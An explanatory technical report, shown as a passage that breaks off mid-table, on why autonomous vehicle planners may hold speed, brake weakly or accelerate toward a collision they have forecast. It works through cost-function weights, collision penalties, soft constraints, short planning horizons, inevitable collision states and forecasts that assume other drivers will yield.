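# Predicted collisions ignored by autonomous vehicle planners: why a car may keep going, or accelerate, toward a hazard it has forecast

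## From a forecast to the brakes: how a self-driving car decides

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car in place of a human. Several times a second, it forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds and chooses the car's path and speed accordingly. If it forecasts that one of them will cross the car's path, it normally brakes or steers to avoid them. In some crashes, the software's forecast pointed to a collision, but the car kept its speed, braked late or weakly, or sped up. How this can happen depends on what each part of the software passes to the next.

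A car is travelling along a city street at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. At its current speed, the car will reach the pedestrian's path in about 2.7 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, which passengers would notice but not mind much, would stop it in about 21 metres. Engineers call the car whose software is under discussion the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from everything else on the road.

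### From the sensors to a forecast

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of driving software, describes the classical design as a chain of modules: perception, prediction, planning and control. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, counts prediction as part of perception, alongside detection and tracking, but the division of labour is much the same.

First, a detector turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and a confidence score. The software usually drops objects whose score falls below a threshold. *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a planner from the company Waabi, points out that later stages never receive the discarded objects. Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next, so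 that separate sightings become one pedestrian walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second.

The prediction module takes the tracked objects and forecasts the probable future paths of each road user. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined one such system after a fatal crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber's test software generated several possible paths for an object from the goal typical of its class and its recorded movement. For example, if the software classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally assigned it the goal of continuing along that lane. A wrong class could therefore produce a wrong path even when the sensors had located the object correctly.

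Later systems learn the forecasts from data. An older article on the robotaxi company Zoox, Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, describes a neural network that takes as input a bird's-eye picture of the scene with about 60 layers of information, one of which might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. Every tenth of a second, the network calculates a probability distribution over each moving road user's possible paths for about the next eight seconds. The forecast for the pedestrian at the kerb might be a 70 per cent chance of walking straight across, 20 per cent of stopping at the edge of the lane and 10 per cent of turning back. A "predicted collision" therefore nearly always has a probability attached, and the size of that probability matters a great deal in judging afterwards whether the car should have braked.

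The planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), it receives the forecast paths, the car's own location and the map, and conventionally chooses a route to the destination, then a behaviour, then an exact motion. For the pedestrian, the behaviour stage determines whether to yield or go on, and the motion stage determines how hard to brake and where to stop. Control then converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, so it applies the brakes only if the plan includes braking.

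Newer designs separate these steps less clearly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. The system still makes forecasts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists predictions of other road users' behaviour among the model's outputs, along with trajectories for the car itself. Some neural networks plan directly from sensor data and produce forecasts only as a by-product, if at all.

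### The cheapest trajectory

A planner of the common kind does not work out the right response from first principles. It generates a large number of candidate trajectories, each one a possible path and speed profile, and compares them. The candidates of Biswas and colleagues run five seconds into the future, which is their planning horizon, and include following the lane, changing lanes, edging around an obstacle and braking hard. Each candidate then gets a score from a cost function, a formula that adds up everything undesirable about it:

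J(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + w_N f_N(τ)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory. Each f measures one kind of badness, such as the likelihood of a collision, discomfort, a broken traffic rule or slow progress, and each weight w sets how much that term counts relative to the others. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest J, even when every candidate is bad.

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) show in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* how a forecast enters such a sum. Their software divides the road into a grid and estimates, at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead, the probability that a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle will occupy each cell. For each moment of a candidate trajectory, the collision term takes the highest probability among the cells the car would cover and multiplies it by a weight. Another term multiplies the probability of occupancy within a safety margin around the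 car by the car's speed, so passing close to a pedestrian whose next step is uncertain adds more to the sum at 40 km/h than at 15.

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 100 points to hitting the pedestrian, 10 to the discomfort and lost time of gentle braking, and 22 to those of hard braking, and that either kind of braking removes the danger. If the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance that the pedestrian will be in the way, holding speed has an expected penalty of 20 points, so the car brakes gently. At 5 per cent, the expected penalty is only 5 points and the car drives on. This is not a malfunction, because a car that braked for every remote possibility would hardly move in a city. But if the collision penalty is cut from 100 points to 15, the car drives on even at 50 per cent, because the expected penalty of 7.5 points is still less than 10, although the forecast is no worse than before.

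Engineers can set the weights by hand or fit them to human driving. Biswas and colleagues fit theirs so that an expert's trajectory scores better than the alternatives, and by a wider margin when the alternative hits something. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a similar scheme at the self-driving truck company Aurora. The software proposes many behaviours, ranks them by costs learned mainly from expert drivers and follows the best one, repeating this many times per second.

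In the simulations of Sadat and colleagues, the car followed each plan for a tenth of a second before the planner produced a new one. At that rate, the planner would produce 27 plans in the 2.7 seconds between the kerb and the impact. If the car never slows for the pedestrian, the planner has ranked driving on above every alternative more than two dozen times in a row, each time with fresh sensor data, so a single unlucky choice can't explain the failure to brake.

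### Constraints, and a second check

Planners can also use hard constraints, which rule out any trajectory that breaks them, however well it scores otherwise. A trajectory may break a soft constraint, but doing so adds a penalty to the cost function. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) uses both. Avoiding positions where the car would collide with another road user is a hard constraint, while keeping a minimum time gap behind the vehicle ahead is a soft one. Bagnell describes similar fixed requirements at Aurora, such as keeping the truck on the roadway, and says that many of them exist for very rare situations, where behaviour learned from data is weakest.

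If "do not collide" is a hard constraint, the planner has no solution when every candidate trajectory violates it, yet the car still has to do something. *AutoMPC* (2025), a tool that generates driving controllers, avoids this by making the edges of the car's permitted corridor soft and penalizing the car according to how far it oversteps them. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a study of fast off-road vehicles, points out that all violations of a hard constraint are equivalent. A touch at walking pace and an impact at 40 km/h therefore fail the test alike, whereas a soft constraint can penalize the worse violation more heavily. When forecasts are probabilistic, somebody also has to decide how unlikely one of the pedestrian's possible paths must be before the car may drive through it.

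A separate collision checker may run alongside the planner, testing whether the car's current or planned path will hit something and intervening if so. Zoox (2026) describes a checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge the main system's trajectory. Waymo describes a comparable "validation layer" that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither says how often the checker intervenes or how long before an impact it does so. Sadat and colleagues (2020) objected to this general arrangement because the industry's back-up systems learn separately from the main one, which makes it hard to decide which to trust when they disagree.

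### Five situations that look alike from outside

A bystander can see that a car did not slow down for a pedestrian, but not why. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, describes a similar case in which a vehicle fails to move off at a green light. The software may have missed the signal, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made a bad decision, and engineers need the system's internal predictions to find out which. It helps to distinguish five explanations for a car that does not brake.

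The software may never have detected the pedestrian, because the detector's confidence stayed below the threshold or a parked van blocked the view. In that case, it did not track the pedestrian, forecast their movement, or penalize paths that would hit them.

A car that keeps going toward a pedestrian may have detected the person but forecast the wrong path. A sensible plan can rest on a bad forecast, as it can in the open-source driving software Autoware. Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes a module that compares when the car and the pedestrian will each reach the possible collision point. In the documentation's example settings, the module plans no stop if the car is due there at least four seconds before the pedestrian. If the pedestrian then breaks into a run, the two could reach that point together, but the software planned no stop because it had forecast no collision.

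The forecasts can also include a collision that does not involve the ego vehicle, such as a car in the next lane hitting the pedestrian. The collision term of Sadat and colleagues counts only the space that the ego vehicle would cover, with its margin, so this crash adds nothing to the cost of any candidate. Yet it may throw the pedestrian into the ego vehicle's lane a second later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes a similar case in San Francisco in 2023, in which a robotaxi's forecasts for a pedestrian and a neighbouring car were consistent with a collision that its software did not consider.

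A planner may also keep driving because its cost function penalized the predicted collision but other costs outweighed the penalty. In this case, the forecast put the pedestrian in the ego vehicle's path, and driving on still had the lowest total cost. A record of the forecast and the missing braking is not enough to prove this. Ruling out the other explanations requires the scores of the rejected candidates, or at least the weights.

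Finally, a rule may have held back the response. Autoware's crosswalk module has an optional setting that cancels a planned stop if stopping would take more deceleration than a set limit. The rest of the software can still brake, but the setting can remove the module's stop when a pedestrian appears late and the car would have to brake hard. Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a broader rule. After several seconds of wrong forecasts, its software recognised that a collision was imminent, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared false alarms.

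This report mainly concerns situations in which the software had already forecast a collision. Either the planner assigned no penalty to a collision between other road users, other penalties outweighed the penalty for the collision, or a rule withheld the response. Missed detections and wrong forecasts are included for contrast. They need different repairs, since a better sensor doesn't help a car whose planner had the right forecast and still scored driving on as the better option. A single crash can involve more than one of these conditions, as the Tempe crash did, and each stretch of time then needs its own explanation.

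A car can "ignore" a predicted collision by failing to brake, braking too little or accelerating, and each needs separate evidence. To show a failure to brake, investigators have to compare the time of the forecast with that of the first brake command. To show that a car braked too little, they must also know how much deceleration the tyres and the road allowed, and how much the plan specified. Acceleration is the easiest to misread, because a car may be gaining speed for a reason that arose before the hazard appeared. The Tempe car began to speed up for a higher speed limit more than four seconds before its radar first registered the pedestrian. To show that a car accelerated toward a collision it had predicted, investigators need a plan that the software computed after the forecast and that still increased the car's speed.

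## What the mathematics shows: cost functions that prefer not to brake

Researchers have published the cost functions of many planners, so a reader can work out on paper what a car would do with a given forecast. Most of these formulas fit one pattern:

J(τ) = w₁·collision(τ) + w₂·headway(τ) + w₃·comfort(τ) + w₄·progress(τ) + w₅·rules(τ)

The collision term rises with the chance of hitting another road user, and the headway term rises when the car follows too closely. Sadat and colleagues base the headway term on whether the car could still slow down smoothly if the vehicle in front braked hard. Biswas and colleagues' comfort term sums the squares of acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and path curvature. Their progress term is negative, so every metre covered lowers the total. Their rule terms penalize speeding and crossing solid lane boundaries.

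Braking for a pedestrian makes a candidate trajectory score worse on both comfort and progress. Only the collision and headway terms can outweigh that, so whether the planner chooses to brake depends heavily on how the designers define the cost of a collision.

### How planners charge for a collision

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DSDNet*, a planner from Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto, use a fixed collision charge, λ, which they multiply by the probability of the forecast:

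C(τ) = C_traj(τ) + λ · Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ · hit(τ, sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢₖ is the k-th forecast path of road user i and pᵢₖ is its probability. The function "hit" equals 1 if the candidate collides with that path and 0 if it doesn't. A neural network, C_traj, scores everything else about the candidate. The planner adds the collision penalty once for each forecast path the candidate hits, however long the overlap would last and however fast the car would be going. Weighting by probability reduced collisions in tests on recorded drives. When the planner used all the forecast paths, 0.26 per cent of its plans hit another road user within three seconds, compared with 0.45 per cent when it used only the most likely path and 0.60 per cent when it used no forecasts.

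The planner of Sadat and colleagues adds up its charge over time instead:

collision(τ) = Σₜ [ w_c · o(τ, t) + w_cv · o_m(τ, t) · v(τ, t) ]

Here o is the highest occupancy probability under the car at instant t, o_m is the same quantity with the safety margin included, and v is the car's speed. A candidate that overlaps a pedestrian at three of the half-second instants incurs the penalty three times.

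Biswas and colleagues also sum over time, but they give early contact more weight:

collision(τ) = w · Σₜ (T − t) · o(τ, t)

With ten half-second steps, an overlap in the very first step counts ten times as much as one in the last.

| Planner | Charge for a collision | Grows with time spent overlapping? | Depends on speed? | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Fixed amount × probability of the path | No | No | 3 s |
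| Sadat and colleagues | Probability of occupancy at each instant | Yes | In one of two terms | 5 s |
| Biswas and colleagues | Probability of occupancy at each step, more for early steps | Yes | No | 5 s |

None of the three formulas ends the calculation at first contact. A real car stops or changes course when it hits something, but a candidate trajectory continues through the pedestrian. The formula of Biswas and colleagues also counts the distance covered after the crash as progress, which improves the trajectory's score.

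One published cost term, called "contingency," penalizes situations in which a collision is certain even at maximum deceleration, assuming the car stays in its lane. It belongs to the hand-tuned expert planner whose driving Biswas and colleagues used to train their own planner. The trained planner's cost function has no such term.

The numbers in the examples that follow are illustrations, except where a named planner supplies them.

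### Small probabilities

In the previous section's example, the planner braked once the expected penalty for driving on exceeded the cost of braking. If braking removes the danger entirely, the threshold probability is the cost of braking divided by the cost of a collision:

p* = B / C

With a penalty of 4 for braking and 100 for a collision, the planner brakes when the probability of a collision is above 4 per cent. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.4 per cent, but it also makes the car stop unnecessarily more often. If the forecasts are accurate, a hazard with a probability of 4 per cent leads to a collision once in 25 times, so 24 of every 25 stops at that threshold are unnecessary. At 0.4 per cent, 249 of every 250 are unnecessary. Each unnecessary stop annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

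The cost of braking also rises as the car approaches. Suppose the comfort term adds up squared deceleration over time, as Biswas and colleagues' does. A car travelling at 10 m/s that starts braking 25 m from a pedestrian's path must decelerate at 2 m/s² for five seconds to stop in time, which adds 2² × 5 = 20 points. If it waits until it is 12.5 m away, it must decelerate at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, which adds 4² × 2.5 = 40 points. This doubles the collision probability needed to justify braking, so a planner that narrowly decided against braking at 25 m will drive on again at 12.5 m unless the forecast probability has doubled too. It often will have, because forecasts tend to become more certain as the car gets closer, but a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb can keep the probability low until the cost of braking is very high.

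*Planning by Simulation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives all five of its planner's weights, so this calculation can be done with real figures. The formula penalizes closeness to other vehicles with a weight of 14 and acceleration outside a range of −5 to 4 m/s² with a weight of 1. The signs of the published weights only make sense if the planner maximizes the total, so the figures here are the sizes of the penalties. Complete overlap with another vehicle carries a penalty of just under 14 points per time step, at any speed. The acceleration penalty is less than one point per step for braking at 5 m/s², but it rises steeply beyond that limit and reaches 45 at 8 m/s², which is close to the most that tyres can manage on dry asphalt. The formula therefore penalizes any braking harder than about 5.9 m/s² more per step than complete overlap with another vehicle.

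This planner's cost function favors early, moderate braking and strongly penalizes an emergency stop. Niu and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on recorded city traffic. Its candidate trajectories move smoothly toward a target speed, so they may seldom include an emergency stop at all. The example shows how easily a limit meant to rule out violent driving can outweigh the collision term.

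Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of the cost function's weights. They trained the network that forecasts occupancy and froze it, then fitted the weights to different sets of simulated highway driving. With weights fitted to difficult scenarios, such as vehicles cutting in or braking suddenly, the car crashed in 1.6 per cent of difficult test scenarios. The crash rate in those tests was 36.3 per cent with weights fitted to ordinary traffic, and 8.9 per cent with weights fitted to an equal mixture of the two. The version that crashed most also gave the smoothest ride, with half the jerk of the version that crashed least.

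The planner thus drove fairly safely with one set of weights and dangerously with another. Every version used the same forecasting network, so the difference must have started with the weights. The comparison is imperfect because each version's driving led to different situations, and therefore different forecasts, and because the results don't separate hazards the network forecast from those it missed. Deleting the collision term raised the crash rate by only 5.3 percentage points, probably because the planner has separate terms that penalize coming close to other vehicles.

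### A crash on every path

Now suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and is 10 m from a stationary obstacle with no room to swerve. Even braking at 8 m/s², it needs 12.25 m to stop, so every candidate trajectory ends in a collision. Mitigation braking, which lowers the impact speed, is the only useful option left.

| Candidate | Comfort, progress and other costs | Total with a fixed charge of 100 | Impact speed | Total with a charge of ½ × (impact speed)² |
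|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 13 | 113 | 6.0 m/s | 31 |
| Hold speed | 2 | 102 | 14.0 m/s | 100 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1 | 101 | 15.4 m/s | 119 |

With a fixed collision penalty, the planner accelerates, because accelerating scores slightly better for progress than holding speed and the penalty is the same either way. Raising the penalty after such a crash does not change the planner's choice, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's total. With a penalty of a million points, the totals are 1,000,013, 1,000,002 and 1,000,001, and accelerating still has the lowest.

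Adding a penalty that grows with the square of the impact speed reverses the ranking. The square is a natural choice because a car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed. The penalty can be small. In this example, braking ranks first with any coefficient above about 0.07, and the table uses 0.5. Severity also depends on what the car hits, and Waymo's software gives objects a "damage score".

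Zeng and colleagues argue that their fixed collision penalty, λ, gives a dangerous trajectory such a high cost that the planner rejects it, which is true as long as another candidate avoids the collision. When every candidate collides, λ cancels out and the choice depends only on C_traj, a neural network trained on human driving. The network may have learned to give braking a lower cost in such situations, but the formula doesn't require this. The training doesn't help much, because it also treats every collision with another road user as equally bad.

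This failure requires unusual conditions. Zeng and colleagues' planner compares 200 candidate trajectories, many of them curved, so the hazard has to be close before all of them hit it. There must also be no candidate that reduces the forecast risk. If braking would avoid the pedestrian on forecast paths with a combined probability of 40%, the expected collision penalty for braking falls from 100 to 60, and the planner chooses it by a wide margin. The danger is greatest when the hazard is close and certain, which is also when an observer would most expect the car to brake.

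### Charging by the moment

Formulas that sum over time have a different weakness, because they can penalize a fast collision less than a slow one. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane and some part of the car would overlap with them along 7 m of its path. The overlap lasts 1.4 seconds at 5 m/s and half a second at 14 m/s. If the planner adds 40 points for each half-second time step of overlap, the total penalty is about 120 points at the lower speed and about 40 at the higher one. A car can't switch between 5 and 14 m/s instantly, so the gap between the candidates it actually compares would be smaller, but this term would still favor the faster one.

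The speed-dependent term of Sadat and colleagues corrects this only in part. The faster car receives a larger penalty at each instant, but over fewer instants. Speed multiplied by the time spent in the stretch equals the length of the stretch, which is 7 m for both crossings. For a pedestrian who stays in the lane, the total penalty from this term is therefore about the same for both candidates, while the plain overlap term is still lower for the faster one. The speed-dependent term works better for a pedestrian who is in the lane only briefly, because the number of penalised instants then depends less on the car's speed.

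Checking for collisions only at intervals can make the problem worse. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10 m between checks half a second apart, so a 7 m conflict can fall entirely between them and add no penalty. Biswas and colleagues noticed this danger at highway speeds, where a car travels 15 m in half a second. Their planner extends the car's outline to cover all the ground it crosses during each step.

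Their extra weight on early contact also affects which candidate has the lower total. Suppose the 7 m stretch begins 16 m ahead. At 5 m/s, the car overlaps with the pedestrian during the last four of the ten steps, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. At 14 m/s, it overlaps during the third and fourth steps, with weights of 8 and 7, for a total of 15. The slower candidate now has the lower total, as it should. But if the stretch begins only 1 m ahead, the totals are 34 for the slow crossing and 19 for the fast one, so the faster candidate is favored again. The weighting favors later collisions, but when there is little time to delay a collision, the total depends mainly on how long the overlap lasts.

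Speeding up is sometimes correct. If the pedestrian has not yet reached the lane, the car may avoid them completely by passing first, and a good planner should be able to find that solution. The formula fails when both candidates hit the pedestrian and it scores the shorter overlap as less harmful. Designers can prevent this by ending the calculation at first contact and penalizing the car's speed at that moment.

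### Plans that end too soon

A forecast can extend further ahead than the plan. Suppose the software forecasts eight seconds ahead but scores candidate plans over a horizon of only two. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a two-second plan covers 40 m. A stationary truck 90 m ahead is in the forecast, but no candidate plan reaches it, so driving on incurs no collision penalty. The collision first appears in a plan when the truck is 40 m away, and by then the car must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. With a five-second horizon, it would have started braking at 100 m and needed only 2 m/s².

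For a stationary obstacle, the general rule is simple. A car at speed v with a horizon of H seconds first registers the collision at a distance of v × H, and stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of

a = v² / (2vH) = v / (2H)

With the three-second horizon of Zeng and colleagues, the required deceleration is 3.3 m/s² at 20 m/s and 5 m/s² at 30 m/s. The latter is hard braking, though well within a car's ability on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking from 20 m/s at 40 m would still hit the truck at about 9 m/s. A short horizon also worsens the other problems, because the planner first takes the hazard into account when the braking needed already carries a high penalty.

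Sadat and colleagues add a cost for the deceleration that the car would need after its last planned point to obey an upcoming speed limit, stop sign or red light. They describe no equivalent for a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle, although the headway term covers the vehicle directly in front. In *Connecting the Dots* (2023), van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues deliberately postpone braking. Their planner calculates the deceleration needed to stop before an object, v²/2x, where x is the distance to it. In principle, if this is below a threshold, the planner sets the collision probability to zero because the car still has time to brake, although in practice they smooth the transition. With a threshold of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 14 m/s would discount an obstacle in its lane until it was about 20 m away. This prevents much unnecessary braking, but it leaves little margin if the road is slippery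 or the distance estimate is wrong.

At some point it becomes too late. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave this point a formal definition. A state s, meaning the car's position, speed and heading at a given moment, is an inevitable collision state if every possible sequence of steering, throttle and brake commands leads to a collision sooner or later. If Φ is the set of all such sequences and φ(s, t) is where the car will be at time t after following one of them, then

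s is an inevitable collision state if, for every φ in Φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision.

The car can enter such a state while still some distance from the obstacle. *The region of inevitable collision*, an excerpt on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. At low speeds the set of these states is barely larger than the obstacle, but it grows sharply as speed increases.

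*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) used the idea to test robots' collision-avoidance methods. It argued that a safe method must account for the robot's own dynamics and the future motion of other objects, and must look infinitely far ahead, or at least until the robot reaches a safe goal. Looking ahead by the robot's stopping time is enough when the objects are stationary, but when they move, a collision may lie beyond any horizon the designer picks.

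Fraichard's formula for two objects approaching head-on shows how quickly the margin disappears. If the robot travels at v, the other object approaches at a constant speed v_b and the robot can decelerate at a, then the robot needs a distance of

d = (v + v_b)² / (2a)

to avoid it without steering. This assumes that the robot stops and then reverses until it is retreating as fast as the other object advances. For two cars that approach each other at 20 m/s, with a = 8 m/s², the distance is 100 m. A two-second plan doesn't register the collision until they are 80 m apart. By then, no amount of braking by the ego vehicle can prevent a crash, and one of the cars has to steer away or the other driver has to brake.

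If its forecasts were right, a planner that stayed out of every inevitable collision state would never have to choose between braking, coasting and accelerating into a crash. Avoiding all such states is hard in practice. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most methods for approximating the set of these states are either too conservative or fail to give a proper guarantee. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that in a crowd the set is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait far too much. They replace the strict test with an estimated probability of collision. This lets the robot move again, but someone must choose an acceptable probability, which brings back the threshold problem.

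Museum guide robots that failed the test had still worked among crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured, as a deliberate provocation, that this was because the people had avoided the robots.

### Constraints with a price

A planner that forbids collisions outright, instead of counting them in its cost function, has no solution when every candidate trajectory collides. Engineers working on model predictive control, a method that repeatedly optimizes a short plan and carries out its first step, have studied this problem for decades. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) reports that most implementations solve it by softening the constraints on the system's state.

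Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, write out the standard method. The hard version minimizes a cost J(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where g measures how far the plan oversteps a limit. The soft version adds a slack variable, ε, which allows a violation but penalizes it:

minimize J(x) + ρ · Σ εᵢ, subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ and εᵢ ≥ 0

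This looks like one more weighted term, and in a sense it is. But a penalty of this form can be exact, which means that the soft version gives the same answer as the hard one whenever the hard one has an answer. The planner then breaks the constraint only if it has no alternative. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, took up such penalties for this type of controller. The condition is that ρ must be large enough:

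ρ > ‖μ*‖_D

Here μ* stands for the Lagrange multipliers of the hard problem. Each multiplier measures how fast the rest of the cost would fall if the planner loosened that constraint slightly. The subscript D marks the dual norm, which for a simple sum of slacks is the largest multiplier. The condition means that the penalty per metre of violation must exceed the reduction in the rest of the cost that the violation could bring.

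The gain depends on the situation, so a penalty can be exact at one moment and too small at the next. For the earlier car at 10 m/s, whose comfort cost is the sum of squared deceleration over time, the comfort cost of stopping within D metres is 500/D points. The constraint is that the car must stop before the pedestrian's path, and the slack is the distance by which it overshoots. If the path is 25 m away, one more metre of stopping distance would save about 0.8 points. At 12.5 m it would save about 3.2. If ρ is 2 points per metre, the planner respects the constraint at 25 m. At 12.5 m, the total cost is lower if the car brakes at about 3.2 m/s² instead of 4, crosses the pedestrian's path at roughly 16 km/h and stops 3.3 m beyond it. The brakes could have stopped the car in time, but overshooting reduced the comfort cost by more than the penalty it added.

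*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* notes that exactness may be lost if the linear penalty ρ is too small, but that a large ρ can also do harm. The form of the penalty matters as well. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes penalties on the square of the violation as popular because they are simple, despite some important disadvantages. One disadvantage is that a squared penalty is close to zero for small violations, so the planner will always slightly exceed a limit that conflicts with its other objectives, whatever the weight.

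You (2022), in *Real Time Motion Planning Using Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator*, turns collision constraints into costs in yet another way, with an exponential function:

b = q₁ · exp(q₂ · g)

The cost is already positive when the car is still outside the limit, so the planner keeps some distance. Once the car is inside, the cost climbs steeply but remains finite. With q₁ = 10, q₂ = 1 and g in metres, the cost is 27 when the car oversteps the limit by 1 m and 74 when it oversteps by 2 m, and a large enough reduction in other cost terms could outweigh either. The planner was tested in more than a hundred hand-designed emergency cases and on a level-3 test vehicle, a car that drives itself under limited conditions with a human ready to take over. A soft collision cost can therefore work well in emergencies if the designer chooses its coefficients carefully.

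When no plan can satisfy the constraints, even a controller with an exact penalty must choose one that violates them. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) find that a controller that penalizes the sum of the violations then makes their total size as small as possible. For a car, the chosen plan depends on how the designer measures size. If the measure is the depth of overlap with a pedestrian, summed over time steps, the fastest crossing may give the smallest total, whereas if it is impact speed, the hardest braking does.

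Zeilinger and colleagues proved their guarantees for linear systems with convex constraints, where every point on a straight line between two allowed points is also allowed. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right faces a non-convex problem, because the obstacle lies between the two allowed paths. The guarantee of an exact penalty then applies only to the best plan near the one under consideration, and the planner may miss a better plan on the other side of the obstacle.

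### Matching a formula to a car

These calculations show how a planner would behave with a particular cost function, but not whether any car on the road uses that function. None of the planners in this section is documented as driving a commercial robotaxi, and a company may combine a flawed cost function with a collision checker that catches the resulting mistakes. The same behaviour can also have several causes. A car that speeds up toward a pedestrian might have a fixed collision penalty, a penalty that is lower for shorter overlaps, or a plan that ends before it reaches the pedestrian's path.

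Engineers with access to the software can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and recomputing the decision. If multiplying the collision penalty by ten makes the car brake, the original penalty was too small for the forecast probability or for the cost of braking. If the ranking stays the same, either every candidate plan received the same collision penalty or none extended far enough to include the collision. Extending the planning horizon distinguishes between these two cases, because a longer plan can include a collision that occurs after the original plan ends. If the car brakes only once the penalty depends on impact speed, the software had predicted the crash but penalised it equally at every speed.

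## Planning on the assumption that others will give way

The calculations so far used the same forecast for every candidate trajectory, so a pedestrian with a 20 per cent chance of being in the way had that chance whether the car braked or drove on. Real road users react to one another, and a planner that ignores this can get stuck. But if the planner accounts for these reactions, it may steer into the path of an approaching vehicle because it predicts that the other driver will brake.

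### The robot that stops

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a mobile robot that treats people as moving obstacles freezes once its surroundings become complex enough, because its planner finds every way forward unsafe.

If the software assumes that each person keeps walking at the same velocity, the area where that person might be grows with every second of the forecast, until these areas cover the floor. Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better forecasts of individuals don't solve the problem, because even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would have to go around a group walking shoulder to shoulder, although they might gladly have let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

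People can cross a crowded room because they make way for each other. Trautman built this cooperation into a robot's forecasts and tested several planners in 488 runs at peak hours in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so leaving cooperation out was not the cautious choice. These results may not carry over to roads, because a driver at 50 km/h can't move aside as easily as a diner on foot.

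Cars face the same problem when they merge. Suppose vehicles in the next lane travel at 10 m/s with 15 m gaps between them. A 5 m car that wants one second of headway in front and behind needs a 25 m gap. If the forecasts are fixed, no such gap opens and the car waits until the traffic thins out. But if the driver behind the gap goes 1 m/s slower for ten seconds, the gap grows to 25 m and the car can merge.

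### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the other driver's reaction inside the planning problem. Their planner looks for the controls u_R that maximize

R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the current situation, R is the car's reward (the opposite of a cost) and u_H* is what the human driver would do in response to u_R. The software calculates that response by treating the driver as a planner too, with a reward function learned from human driving. The car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first, although nobody had programmed it to signal its intentions. In a user study, real people's driving changed in the ways the planner had aimed for.

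The formula computes the driver's best response to the plan the car will follow, as if the driver could see that plan in advance. Over a short enough horizon, a driver may be able to guess the plan from the car's first movements, but a distracted driver won't.

Other systems learn the reaction directly from recorded traffic. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Such a forecast is ego-conditioned, meaning that it takes the ego vehicle's planned path as an input. The probability of each forecast path then varies with the candidate τ, and the expected collision penalty becomes

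λ · Σₖ pₖ(τ) · hit(τ, sₖ)

Pulling out in front of an approaching car might have a high collision penalty under a fixed forecast. The penalty nearly disappears under an ego-conditioned forecast, because the approaching driver brakes in response in most of the predicted futures. Someone who later compared the two vehicles' paths and speeds would see a car that seemed to ignore an obvious collision, although its planner had judged that collision very unlikely.

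### Why recorded driving overstates yielding

The weakness lies in the data. Human drivers usually pull out when they can see that it is safe, so recordings of drivers pulling out are mostly recordings of others letting them in. Take 1,000 invented encounters at a merge:

| | Other driver yields or would have yielded | Other driver does not yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver went | 570 | 30 | 600 |
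| Recorded driver waited | 130 | 270 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

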